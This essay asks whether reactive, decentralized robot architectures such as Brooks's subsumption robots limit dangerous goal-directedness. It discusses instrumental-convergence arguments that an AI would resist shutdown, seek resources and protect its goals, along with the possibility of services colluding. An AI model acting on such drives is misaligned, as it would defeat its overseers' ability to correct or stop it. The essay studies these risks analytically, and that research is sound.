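# Do decentralized reactive architectures limit dangerous goal-directedness?

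## What reactive robots are and why their goals matter to safety

A reactive robot is one whose controller turns current sensor readings directly into movement, with little or no memory and without trying to predict where an action will lead. Several laboratories took up the idea around 1984. Its best-known advocate, Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built robots from many simple behaviours running in parallel, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and turning towards open space. This approach, called behaviour-based robotics, has no central plan, and no single component represents the whole situation or decides for the whole machine.

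These designs matter to AI safety because researchers who worry about advanced AI often worry about goal-directedness, which means acting to bring about an outcome and changing course when something would prevent it. A capable system that coherently pursued an end its makers never intended, over months or years, could try to get around their attempts to correct it as it would any other obstacle. If the danger lies in the long-term pursuit of goals, a system made of local reactions might avoid it by design. But the lack of a central controller could also make the system harder to predict and to audit, which means establishing what it did, why, and what it may do next.

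### Why a harmless goal might be dangerous

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His usual example is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains that a robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. By similar reasoning, it should try to acquire resources, because more time, space, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess includes no reason to avoid hurting people to get them.

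In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made this into a general thesis. He proposed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain "convergent" intermediate goals, because reaching them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. His argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future", a condition that matters a good deal for reactive robots. An agent with such a goal can often do more for it later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival as such. Without a goal about the future, it would not have that reason. Bostrom also noted limits to the thesis. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort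 for an agent that has no easy way to do it, and rivals of similar strength complicate the analysis in ways he thought nobody yet understood.

Researchers still dispute how much the thesis predicts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Only the claim about disempowerment supports the catastrophic conclusion, and he finds that the leading arguments fail to establish that claim.

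Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence, and his model has the merit of showing where foresight enters. An agent stands at a fork in a decision tree. Each branch leads to a smaller tree *t*, from which the agent could still bring about any of a set *L(t)* of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent values the branch at

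$$u(t) = \max_{l \in L(t)} u(l),$$

the expected utility of the best lottery it could still reach, and takes the branch with the highest value. Suppose that staying switched on leaves open everything that shutdown would leave open, and more besides. The maximum over the larger set cannot be lower, whatever the agent finally wants. That is the kernel of truth in the chess-robot story. Often, though, neither set contains the other, and then the better branch can depend on the agent's particular goals. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, power included, ranks all the options an agent might face. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

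An agent that computes *u(t)* has to look ahead through the tree to its endpoints. A reactive controller doesn't do this, but it might still act as though it did if a designer or a training process had shaped its reactions to match. Tarsney's model allows for this because it concerns an agent's choices and doesn't specify the mechanism that produces them.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, told an audience of AI researchers that he did not care whether a system used neural nets, production systems, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures act on all of them. But his argument that a system will clarify and protect its goals assumes the system has "some ability to model the future effects of its actions". He expected powerful systems to end up with roughly the same architecture anyway, through learning and self-improvement. That is a large assumption for the reactive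 robots of the 1980s, which could not model the effects of their actions and had no obvious way of acquiring that ability.

### Two separate distinctions

A deliberative controller uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses among them. A reactive controller maps sensor readings to actions without predicting their results. Both kinds exist in centralized and decentralized forms. A system is centralized if some component holds the whole state or decides for the whole system, and decentralized otherwise. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because behaviour-based robotics moved away from prediction and central control at the same time.

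A thermostat is reactive and centralized, with one component comparing one temperature to one setting. The routine movements of Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972, are a more complex example of reactive control. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes the lists of conditions and actions, called Markov tables, that handled these movements. The program scans a table from the top, carries out the action beside the first condition that holds, and starts again. The table for passing through a doorway works roughly as follows: if the robot is in front of an open door, go through; if it is near an open door, line up with it; if it is near and the door's status is unknown, take a picture; if the door is closed, report failure; otherwise drive to a point near the door. Because the table keeps the robot working towards the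 far side of the door while responding only to current conditions and a few stored facts, such as the door's status, persistence alone doesn't show that a robot is planning.

Tom and Jerry, two identical toy cars from MIT, were reactive and decentralized. Brooks (1990) recounts in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that each car's whole control program fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. One behaviour drove the car towards moving objects and another stopped it when something came too close. Together they made the car chase things while hanging back a little, though neither behaviour referred to the other.

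Shakey as a whole was deliberative and centralized, with one model of its world and one planner. City traffic is deliberative but decentralized, because drivers plan their own routes without anyone planning the overall flow.

Control can be decentralized within a single body or across many. Another MIT robot, Herbert, carried 24 slow processors joined by copper wires, each able to send at most ten short packets of data a second. An ant colony spreads control over thousands of bodies. The safety question applies to both cases, though the answer may differ.

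### How Allen worked

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes the subsumption architecture, Brooks's way of combining behaviours. The first robot to use it was Allen, which was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and a counter for the turning of its wheels. Each layer of control consists of several small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which has a handful of states and moves between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module. The modules share no memory and communicate by sending short messages along fixed wires, though messages often get lost.

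The bottom layer avoids contact. It takes in sonar echoes and treats each one as a force pushing the robot away, a force that weakens with the square of the distance. If echo *i* comes from distance $d_i$ in direction $\hat{u}_i$, the total push is, up to a constant,

$$F = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{u}_i}{d_i^2}.$$

When *F* is large enough, a module called Runaway commands the robot to turn and roll in that direction. A separate module, Collide, sends a halt signal whenever something is directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen finds an empty space and sits there until somebody approaches, then retreats. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. It hit nothing over several hours of running, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

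The middle layer makes the robot wander by producing a random heading every ten seconds or so. A module called Avoid adds this heading, as a vector, to the push *F* from the layer below. The resulting direction roughly follows the random heading but bends away from obstacles.

The top layer sends Allen to distant places. It waits until the robot has sat idle for a few seconds, searches the sonar readings for a long corridor of free space, and stores the angle and distance to its far end as a goal. From then on, the layer adds up the robot's actual movements from the wheel counters, compares the total with the goal, and outputs a new heading to make up the difference.

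Layers interfere with each other by inhibition and suppression. An inhibiting signal blocks a module's output line for a set time, and any messages the module sends during that time are lost. A suppressing signal replaces the usual message on a module's input line, and the module acts on the replacement as it would on the original. In Allen, the top layer inhibits wandering while it looks for a corridor, and its headings then suppress the random ones going into Avoid. Avoid's output in turn suppresses Runaway's at the module that turns the wheels. The halt reflex is unaffected throughout. In the later version of the architecture that Brooks describes, each inhibition or suppression lasts only two ticks of the clock, or 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so a higher layer must keep sending signals to stay in control. If it fails, the layers below still produce simpler but sensible behaviour.

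Suppose Allen has picked the most distant point in the room and set off, and someone steps into its path. The sonars return a strong echo, *F* grows, and the sum inside Avoid swings to one side, so Allen veers. The top layer detects only that the wheel counts no longer match the intended line, and it sends a corrected heading. Nothing in the robot registers that a person has appeared or that the route has changed. Once the person is behind Allen, *F* shrinks and the corrected heading dominates. Brooks's 1986 paper reports that Allen still reached its original goal, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles.

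The same arithmetic can make Allen abandon its goal. If a faulty sonar reading puts the goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancel. Their sum falls below Avoid's threshold, so Avoid sends no heading and Allen stops. After a few idle seconds, Allen starts a new search for a corridor and heads somewhere else, without looking for a way round the wall to its original goal.

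By the definition given earlier, Allen's detour is goal-directed in a small way. Brooks wrote that seemingly goal-directed behaviour in these robots emerges from simpler behaviours that have no goals. That fits Tom and Jerry, but it fits Allen less well, because Allen's top layer stores a goal and corrects towards it. Brooks was more exact in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), where he called the robot "almost entirely reactive" but said that its goal-selecting layer was not. So the persistence in the episode comes mostly from the part of Allen with a memory. Even that part predicts very little, because it measures an error and reduces it without comparing possible routes.

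### Shakey and the cycle that Allen replaced

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) says that when Brooks began this work, most AI researchers thought a mobile robot needed systems for sensing, planning and execution, with information passing from one to the next. In this sense-model-plan-act cycle, the robot senses its surroundings, updates a model of them, uses the model to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the actions, and senses again. Brooks wrote that one pass could often take such robots from one to five minutes or more. Shakey also needed specially prepared rooms, with plain walls, dark baseboards and painted blocks, so that its camera could find the edges of things.

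An experiment with Shakey shows how the cycle helps a robot get around an unexpected obstacle. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the design of the experiment, which the team later carried out and filmed. Shakey's model held 170 logical formulas about rooms, doors and boxes. The experimenters typed in an instruction to block a particular door with a particular box. The planning program, STRIPS, planned five actions: go to a door, go through it, go to the next door, go through that, and push the box into place. Partway through, the experimenters put a box that was not in the model in front of the second door. A vision routine found the path blocked, and another measured the new box, named it BOX3 and added it to the model, noting that it blocked the door. The program that supervised the plan then found another version of it that went through a different room.

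Both robots got around the obstacle. Allen reacted immediately and kept no record of the person it had avoided. Shakey added a new fact to its model of the world, which changed the actions it had planned. Anyone could print out Shakey's model and plan to see why it had turned back.

Neither robot could have resisted shutdown in Omohundro's sense. Allen would have retreated from a person coming to switch it off just as it would from a person coming to look at it, because its bottom layer responds only to nearness. Shakey could predict and choose, but the published lists of its formulas and its planner's actions contain nothing about being on or off, so it could not have planned to protect its power supply. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only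 within the search space its designers gave it, so strategies in the world outside are beyond it by definition. This objection holds for Shakey but weakens as designers widen the search space, and the post itself mentions algorithms with wider ones. The argument for shutdown avoidance therefore applies only to a machine that plans and has a model wide enough to include its own future. Allen did not plan and had no such model, which is why its kind of architecture looks promising to some people and irrelevant to others.

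There are three competing views of such architectures. The first is that local control prevents dangerous optimization, because a system that never predicts the results of its actions cannot search for plans to gain resources or stay switched on. The second is that this protection does not last, because people who want useful systems eventually add planning back. The third is that decentralization only moves goals into the wiring, the surroundings or the group as a whole, and hides them from the people who need to find them.

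## The view that local control prevents long-range optimization

Brooks's robots mostly did without a model of the world. Brooks wrote in 1990 that the world is its own best model because it is always exactly up to date and contains every detail there is to know, so the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough. Relying on sensing has a limitation that matters for safety, because sensors register only the world as it is now, and any scheme for gaining resources or staying switched on involves comparing situations that don't exist yet.

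Such a robot also has no component that holds its purpose. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) describes modules that exchange only small numbers, often of 8 or 16 bits and sometimes of a single bit. A number's meaning depends entirely on what the sender and the receiver do with it. Brooks writes that "Intelligence is in the eye of the observer," and the same is true of purpose. Someone who watches the robot for a while will probably say that it wants something, but that purpose is the observer's description of the combined effect of many small reactions.

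Critics took Brooks to be ruling out every kind of internal representation, mostly because of his paper *Intelligence without Representation*. Jordanous (2020), in a history of the same title, points out that the paper never directly defined "representation". Brooks called the criticism invalid. He rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine, as well as the traditional scheme in which a central store has a symbol for each object and keeps track of it over time. But he allowed partial models, which contain only the aspects of the world that a particular layer needs.

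The claim that local control prevents long-range optimization is easiest to defend for robots that have almost no model of the world. Genghis and Herbert are the clearest examples.

### How Genghis walked

Genghis was a six-legged robot that was about 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes its controller, a network of 57 small state machines. Each leg has its own copy of the same eight machines, which together make up 48 of the 57.

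Each leg has two motors, one to swing it forwards and backwards and one to lift it. The simplest version of the network that can walk uses five machines per leg. Two of them hold the target positions for the two motors. One pushes the leg down whenever it is up, one swings the leg forward whenever it is up, and one lifts the leg when a trigger arrives. Only two further machines serve the whole body. The first sends out the triggers, either to three legs at once every 1.2 seconds or to one leg at a time every 0.4 seconds. The second reads the swing angle $\alpha_i$ of each leg, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and adds them up:

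$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i.$$

If *S* is positive, it sends all six legs a command to move back slightly, and if *S* is negative, a command to move forward slightly. If a leg is in the air, its forward-swing machine suppresses the command.

Suppose a trigger lifts one leg. Because the leg is up, it swings forward by some angle *a*, and *S* rises to *a*. The command to move back then goes out, and *S* returns to zero once each of the five legs on the ground has moved back by *a*/5. Their feet are on the floor, so the body moves forward. Then the raised leg comes down and the next trigger arrives. The robot walks as a side effect of keeping *S* at zero, and no machine in the network contains an instruction to move the body forward.

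This version rocked badly on rough ground, so Brooks gave each leg a reflex that made it yield when the force on its lifting motor got too high. On a test course with one obstacle five centimetres high, the standard deviation of the robot's pitch readings fell from 3.592 to 2.325. But when the body tilted steeply, the extra load on the front or rear legs made them yield, and the robot sagged and tilted further. Genghis could not detect that the reflex was now making things worse. The foresight came from Brooks, who noticed the problem and added two machines that inhibit the reflex at steep tilts, which reduced the standard deviation to 1.921.

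The last few machines let Genghis follow slow-walking people. It stood still until its infrared sensors detected movement, then walked for a little while, with a shorter backswing on the side of the movement so that it turned that way. It could not have briefly turned away from the person to get around a table and catch up on the other side. Turning away would have weakened the only signal that steered it, and none of the machines could predict that the signal would come back stronger.

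### How Herbert fetched cans

Herbert was a robot, programmed by Jon Connell, that wandered around the offices at MIT, took an empty soda can from somebody's desk, and brought it back to where it had started. It had a laser scanner for finding cans, 30 infrared sensors for getting around, a compass, and an arm with simple sensors on the hand. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes more than 40 independent behaviours running on the robot's processors. Brooks explains that the builders imposed two severe restrictions: the robot kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and no behaviour could send a message to another. Each behaviour turned sensor readings into motor commands, and a fixed order of priority resolved conflicts between commands.

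The behaviours therefore had to coordinate through the robot's body and its surroundings. The can-finding behaviour drove Herbert until its arm was lined up with a can, but had no way to start the arm. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started the arm when the wheels stopped. The arm searched for the can with its local sensors and lowered the hand so that the two fingers were on either side of the can. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the grasp made the arm retract. Herbert would go through the same motions if a person handed it a can, because anything that broke the beam made the hand close.

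Herbert found its way home without a map, by following rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". The distance between its fingers determined which rules applied. It followed the outbound rules when its hand was empty and the homeward rules when it held a can, so the can served as the robot's memory of which half of the errand it was on. Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times and navigated for many hours, but its chips tended to work loose from their sockets within about 15 minutes, and it completed the whole errand only in one final demonstration.

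If someone had shut a door on Herbert's way home, Herbert would have had no record of the door three seconds later, and it could not have compared other routes. If fetching a tray first would have let it carry ten cans at once, a planner would have fetched the tray, because the time *b* saved later is greater than the time *c* spent on the trip. No part of Herbert could estimate *b*, so it would always have taken the first can within reach and carried it home.

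A designer can still build a sacrifice into a robot's reactions. Squirt, a 50-gram robot from the same laboratory with a 1,300-byte program, normally looked for a dark spot and stopped there. If its microphones picked up a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, Squirt left the dark, drove towards where the noise had come from, and looked for a new dark spot nearby. Over time, it moved towards the centre of activity. Squirt's designers had chosen this trade in advance, which an observer might describe as giving up one hiding place for a better one, and Squirt could not make any other trade.

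### A safety argument from reactive robots

This is what makes such machines attractive from a safety point of view. If a robot can make only the trades that someone built into it, it won't discover for itself that resisting shutdown helps it collect cans. As an argument:

1. To pursue a dangerous end over a long period, a system needs a goal that persists, a model of the consequences of its actions, and command over all those actions, so that they serve the goal together.
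2. A system of local reactive controllers has no persistent goal.
3. It has no model of consequences.
4. It has no component with command over all its actions.
5. So it cannot pursue a dangerous end over a long period.

According to premise 1, each of the three ingredients is necessary, so the conclusion follows if any one is missing. The argument therefore still works if two of premises 2, 3 and 4 are false. This is useful because some of Brooks's own robots are counterexamples to those premises. Allen's top layer stored a goal, and Toto, which Maja Matarić built in the same laboratory, also had a map.

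Toto wandered along walls and corridors using sonar. Whenever it came to a new landmark, an unused cluster of state machines began to represent that place and formed links to the clusters for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to send Toto to a known landmark, activation spread from that landmark's cluster along the links and guided the robot there. According to Brooks, the system contained no overall path, only local pieces of information that together got the robot to the right place. Toto still fits premise 4, because no component decided everything, but for the length of a trip it had a goal and used a model to reach it.

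The architecture itself guarantees little, and Herbert was harmless mostly because of what its builders chose to leave out. Brooks wrote that a subsumption system can hold state and is "not at all constrained to be purely reactive". He did think that it limited search, because a program can't create new nodes while a search is running, so the designer has to fix the size of the search beforehand. But he also noted that the underlying model of computation is Turing equivalent, so in principle it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Conventional data structures are possible in it, though "hardly within the spirit".

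Premise 1 is the weakest, however. Herbert completed a multi-stage errand without any of the three ingredients. If someone had taken the can out of its hand on the way home, the change in its fingers would have switched it back to the outbound rules, and it would have gone looking for another can. This is goal-directed behaviour on a small scale. So premise 1 is false for small, harmless goals, and anyone who defends it has to explain why it would be true for large, dangerous ones.

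Herbert's rules got it home because Connell had designed them carefully for the doors it would pass through. People trying to stop a dangerous system would do things that no designer had prepared it for, and a system without a model would have no way to work out a response. This suggests a narrower premise, that a system needs a model of consequences to pursue a goal in circumstances that nothing has already shaped its reactions for. This premise is much more plausible than the original, but it offers less protection, because training or evolution can shape reactions without anyone intending the result, and could do so for a very wide range of circumstances. How wide a range reactions alone can cover is partly a mathematical question, which robots as simple as Herbert can't settle.

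Brooks was writing about how to build intelligence, and he doesn't discuss the risk of losing control of AI in these papers. His ambitions also fit awkwardly with a safety argument based on his robots. He believed that his approach could be extended to "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, though he called this an empirical question. He also expected planning and modelling to emerge from the interaction of behaviours, as they arguably did in Toto. If he was right, a large enough system of this kind would be able to plan, and its architecture would no longer prevent long-range optimization. The protection might last if he was wrong, but only for systems that can't do much. For reactive architectures to make powerful AI safe, the approach would have to scale up to useful work without long-range planning ever emerging.

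### Bounded services in place of one agent

Brooks once imagined a colony of tiny robots with the sole purpose of keeping a television screen clean, living on the screen and drawing power from its electron beam. He was thinking about cheap manufacturing, but Drexler (2019) later proposed a similar idea for very capable AI. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. Developers could get the same range of abilities from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text, proposing a design, or predicting whether people would approve of the result. Some services would develop new ones.

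Drexler's components are not reactive in Herbert's sense, because they may predict the consequences of actions, and do so with superhuman skill. His case therefore depends on keeping each goal small and dividing up command, not on the absence of a world model.

Drexler argues that a sufficiently rational AI need not be steering the world towards anything, although the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is often taken to imply that it must. The theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency must act so as to maximize the expected value of some utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. But the conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, as does a system that values all outcomes equally. So does any system that acts only once, because a single choice can't be inconsistent with another. A translation service takes in one string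 of text and puts out another, and it can use any amount of knowledge to do so without placing a value on anything that happens afterwards. Drexler adds that digital systems can cleanly separate performing a task from accumulating what the system learns from it, which is roughly Herbert's three-second limit applied to a far more capable system.

Drexler also argues that stronger optimization can make a service safer. Abilities that a task doesn't require use up computing power, so a developer who wants efficiency will tend to remove them. He concludes that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. This argument is weaker now that the same general-purpose language models translate, write software and make plans. Drexler can still point to the report's claim that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow task, but then safety depends on how people use the system,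 which they can change without retraining it.

His argument about divided command is stronger. There is no standard way to add the utilities of several agents into one, and game theory shows that interacting rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. So a set of rational services need not behave like one rational agent. Designers can also set services against each other, such as by having one criticize the actions another proposes. Services that adapt to one another might collude, but a fixed function cannot negotiate or adjust its behaviour to suit another system's purpose. A component also cannot pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages.

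Drexler concedes that people could combine services into the kind of agent he wants to avoid. He also says that, because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems, the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour "must be a real concern". But he thinks services will probably often interact in perverse ways, so researchers will have plenty of experience with such problems and won't abruptly face a powerful agent unprepared. This is a forecast about the order in which problems will appear, and dividing the work into services doesn't guarantee that order.

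### Shah and Dai on AI without goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more general case at about the same time. He had entered the field thinking that the problem was to give an AI the right utility function, but he came to believe that this framing assumed too much. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching through them and scoring their consequences. No theorem about consistent choice rules this out, even for a very intelligent system. Herbert is a small working example of such an algorithm, though it is not evidence about whether one could be highly intelligent. Shah did not claim to know how to build an intelligent one, but he argued that nobody knew enough to dismiss the possibility, and that the difficulty of aligning systems that maximize a function was a good reason to explore it.

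Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, asked whether Shah was more hopeful about such designs or only thought them worth investigating. Dai was about equally pessimistic about these designs and about systems that pursue goals, which have safety problems but also advantages that may be hard to replace.

One advantage of building AI with goals is that researchers have a developed mathematics of agents with goals and nothing comparable for the alternatives. Shah thought that an adequate solution without a formal theory would very likely be good enough, and that there wasn't time for a formal one anyway. Dai answered that theory also keeps people from getting confused when they reason informally. For example, Dai found it hard to think clearly about AI that accepts correction from people when it wasn't pursuing a goal. Shah strongly agreed, and called this the biggest downside of trying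 to build AI without goals.

Dai next argued that an AI that simply does what people ask is only as safe as those people, who could be corrupted or make some other serious mistake before they thought to ask for anything better. An AI with a fixed goal of deferring to what idealized humans would want might avoid this. Shah at first objected that any goal has to come from humans and so would carry their faults. He later agreed that a goal-directed system aimed at idealized humans could solve the problem, and that it was unclear whether a system without goals could do anything similar. His concession applies especially to Brooks-style robots, because a machine that reacts only to the present has no way to keep pursuing a goal that its users have abandoned.

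Shah had already said that highly capable AI would probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. But he argued that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks once its builders take that risk into account. If builders could be convinced of this, systems without goals would not need to be as efficient to compete. He acknowledged that people might build the dangerous systems anyway, because they underestimated the risk or were racing one another.

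## The view that useful robots need planning

Herbert could neither have planned to resist shutdown nor made a pot of tea. On a more sceptical view of reactive robots, both limits have the same explanation, and such robots are safe only while people ask little of them. On this view, anyone who wants more from a robot will give it a memory, then a map, and then some way to compare courses of action. Shah's remark that goal-directed systems are economically efficient supports this view. Robotics is a good place to test it, because engineers began trying to get more out of Brooks-style robots in the late 1980s and left a record of what they added.

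### Jigsaws and tea

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) addressed the idea that 97% of human activity might run without concepts, which he describes as Brooks's challenge to the field. For Kirsh, a creature has a concept if it can identify what several things have in common and combine that with other ideas, including ideas about how things might have been.

Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, concedes much to Brooks, including that some tasks need no planning. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can see whether a piece matches a gap, or try the piece and learn from the misfit which corner to look at. One correct placement never spoils another, and the puzzle has no traps or dead ends, so the player has no reason to look ahead. Kirsh calls such behaviour "situation-determined". It works when the creature can perceive enough cues from where it is, and when no action that looks right locally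 will do irreversible harm later.

Making tea for guests doesn't meet these conditions. Simple control systems like Herbert's could handle the pouring and stirring, but the tea-maker first has to set out enough water, cups, saucers and biscuits for everyone. How to load the tray depends on how many things are still to go on it, how well they stack, and how steady the load must be for the walk to the parlour. The tea-maker can't learn any of this by looking at the cup in hand.

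Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that go beyond the present situation:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, including future dangers
- seeing a situation objectively, as when following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs
- creative activity, including much of language use.

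He was writing about intelligence, not safety, but his argument also raises a safety concern. To avoid being switched off, a machine would have to predict what people were going to do and take precautions before they did it. A robot that could run a tea party would already have some of both abilities.

Kirsh thought household robots would also need a better way to handle competing desires. A reactive robot choosing a midnight snack would follow his "refrigerator model" of desire: it opens the door, and whichever need has built up the most, hunger or thirst, determines what it takes. This works for a few needs in a fixed order. It fails for someone who would trade a nasty breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, because that choice involves taste, comfort and diet as well as hunger, and the lunch isn't in front of them when they choose.

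A robot that can't plan also has trouble recovering from failures. When the standard fixes don't work on a radio, a repairman can reason about what is wrong inside it, but a robot with a short list of fixes can only try each one and then stop. The same visible fault may also need different repairs on different days.

Brooks could reply that tea parties are not typical of ordinary life. He lists as one of the field's key realizations that most of what people do from day to day is routine and involves little planning or problem-solving. Kirsh answers with the example of his own drive home. He does most of it on autopilot, but at some point he has to choose between a boulevard and the highway, and he does that by thinking about the consequences.

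A better reply starts from one of Kirsh's concessions. He writes that a creature facing a task like tea-making must either be "pre-tuned to the future" or be able to remember, reason about contingencies, ask for advice and so on. A designer could therefore do the thinking beforehand and build the results into the robot's reactions. Kirsh objects that there are so many possible situations that the state machines would have to be vast, and that the designer would be using concepts to write them. This is a strong objection to Brooks's theory of intelligence but a weaker one to the safety argument, because people who favour reactive robots on safety grounds want the designer to supply the foresight. Their difficulty is the practical one that somebody has to foresee everything, and it is tempting to leave some of that work to the robot.

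Brooks could also say that Kirsh's argument does not require a central planner. Kirsh allows that a machine might have concepts without passing symbols internally. Brooks expected planning to emerge from behaviours, and in a paper on integrating them he writes that planning "can be observed to be happening in the complete system". Toto shows how planning could emerge this way.

### How Toto planned without a planner

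Toto was the robot from Brooks's laboratory that had a map. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Matarić, 1990) describes its three layers of control. One traced the edges of rooms and corridors, one picked out landmarks from the robot's own motion, and one learned the map.

The clusters of state machines that represented landmarks also tracked Toto's position. They passed messages to each other to predict the next landmark, then checked the prediction against the landmark detector's output and a rough position estimate from the compass.

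As excitation spread along the links from the node for the destination, an estimate of the distance built up. Write *w(n, m)* for the distance between neighbouring landmarks *n* and *m*, and *D(n)* for the length of the shortest known route from *n* to the goal. Then *D* is zero at the goal, and everywhere else

$$D(n) = \min_{m}\,[\,w(n,m) + D(m)\,],$$

where *m* runs over the neighbours of *n*. No node needs to see the whole map to work this out. It needs only the distances to its neighbours and the totals that arrive from them.

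Suppose Toto is at a landmark S and has to reach a goal G. One route goes through A, which is 10 metres from S and 4 from G. The other goes through B, which is 3 metres from S and 9 from G. The excitation leaves G and reaches A with a total of 4 and B with a total of 9. Both pass it on, and it reaches S with totals of 14 through A and 12 through B. The node at S therefore gives only the direction to B. Once Toto gets to B, the excitation arriving there directly from G supplies the next direction.

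Suppose a filing cabinet blocks the way from B to G. In a 1992 paper, Matarić reports that when Toto could not reach its goal, it detected the failure, updated the map and found another route. With the link from B to G gone, excitation can reach B only through A and S, a total of 17 metres. Toto goes back to S, then on to A and G. At first it may well be moving away from its goal, which Genghis could not do when following a person.

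Robots showed these abilities in practice. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials in a cluttered office over two months. Conradt (2008) later built a similar map from about 150 independent programs, one for each relevant space. A robot used it to navigate a 60 by 23 metre floor without a global supervisor.

Toto was decentralized throughout, by the definitions used here, and it was deliberative when it chose a route, because it compared the results of going one way or the other before it moved. Brooks wrote that Toto showed behaviour-based systems can make predictions, have goals and make plans without central representations, though he added that these were not plans of the traditional AI kind.

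So a designer can spread control across many small parts and still end up with a robot that plans ahead. The content of its map limited what Toto could plan. The map covered landmarks, links and distances, which let Toto plan a way around a filing cabinet. It didn't include people, so Toto could not have planned around a person who could switch it off.

### Why engineers added layers

Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thought that Herbert had reached the limit of what the subsumption architecture could do. He attributed this partly to a lack of tools for managing complexity, and cited Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour could require redesigning the whole controller. Letting behaviours coordinate through the world, as Herbert's did, mostly didn't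 help them, because situations that look nearly the same can call for different actions depending on what happened earlier.

Herbert itself had run into this problem. Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, relates that when Herbert reached for a can, its arm got in the way of its camera. With no can in view, the searching behaviour would take over from the grasping behaviour, and the robot could never finish picking anything up. The remedy was a timer that let one behaviour switch others off for a while. Bryson calls this the smallest possible addition to a reactive system, since it registered that the robot had made a decision without recording what the decision was. (Brooks's account has no internal communication between Herbert's behaviours, so the two don't quite agree about how strict the design was.)

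Sonar sensors also caused trouble, because a smooth wall can reflect the pulse away from the robot and so register as open space. A purely reactive robot may then drive into the wall, while one that remembers detecting it a moment ago has reason to slow down.

The older sense-model-plan-act robots had the opposite problem. The world could change while they were planning, and if one step of a plan went wrong, they carried out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

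The robot Tooth, completed in 1989, avoided most of these difficulties. It had two 8-bit processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each, and it searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. Its higher layers gave advice to the lower ones instead of overriding their results. Tooth and an outdoor robot called Rocky III, which used the same method, ran many dozens of trials without failing. In Gat's view, their one serious drawback was that they were not "taskable", meaning that somebody had to rewrite Tooth's control program to give it a different job.

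Tooth did its job, and did it better than Herbert, but it lacked flexibility for its users. That was enough to make engineers look for another approach. At least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at nearly the same solution at about the same time.

Their solution has three layers, which Gat distinguishes by what each one stores. The controller stores almost nothing, and anything it does store should expire after a short, fixed time. It runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall or going through a doorway. Gat adds that these behaviours should be able to detect their own failures so that another layer can respond.

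The sequencer stores a record of the past. It chooses which behaviour the controller should run, supplies the settings, and switches behaviours when circumstances change. It normally doesn't search through possible futures, because that would take too long.

The planner, which Gat calls the deliberator, handles prediction. It is slow, so the robot may change behaviour several times before the planner produces an answer. In some versions, the planner writes plans for the sequencer to carry out. In Gat's own version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in charge and calls the planner when needed.

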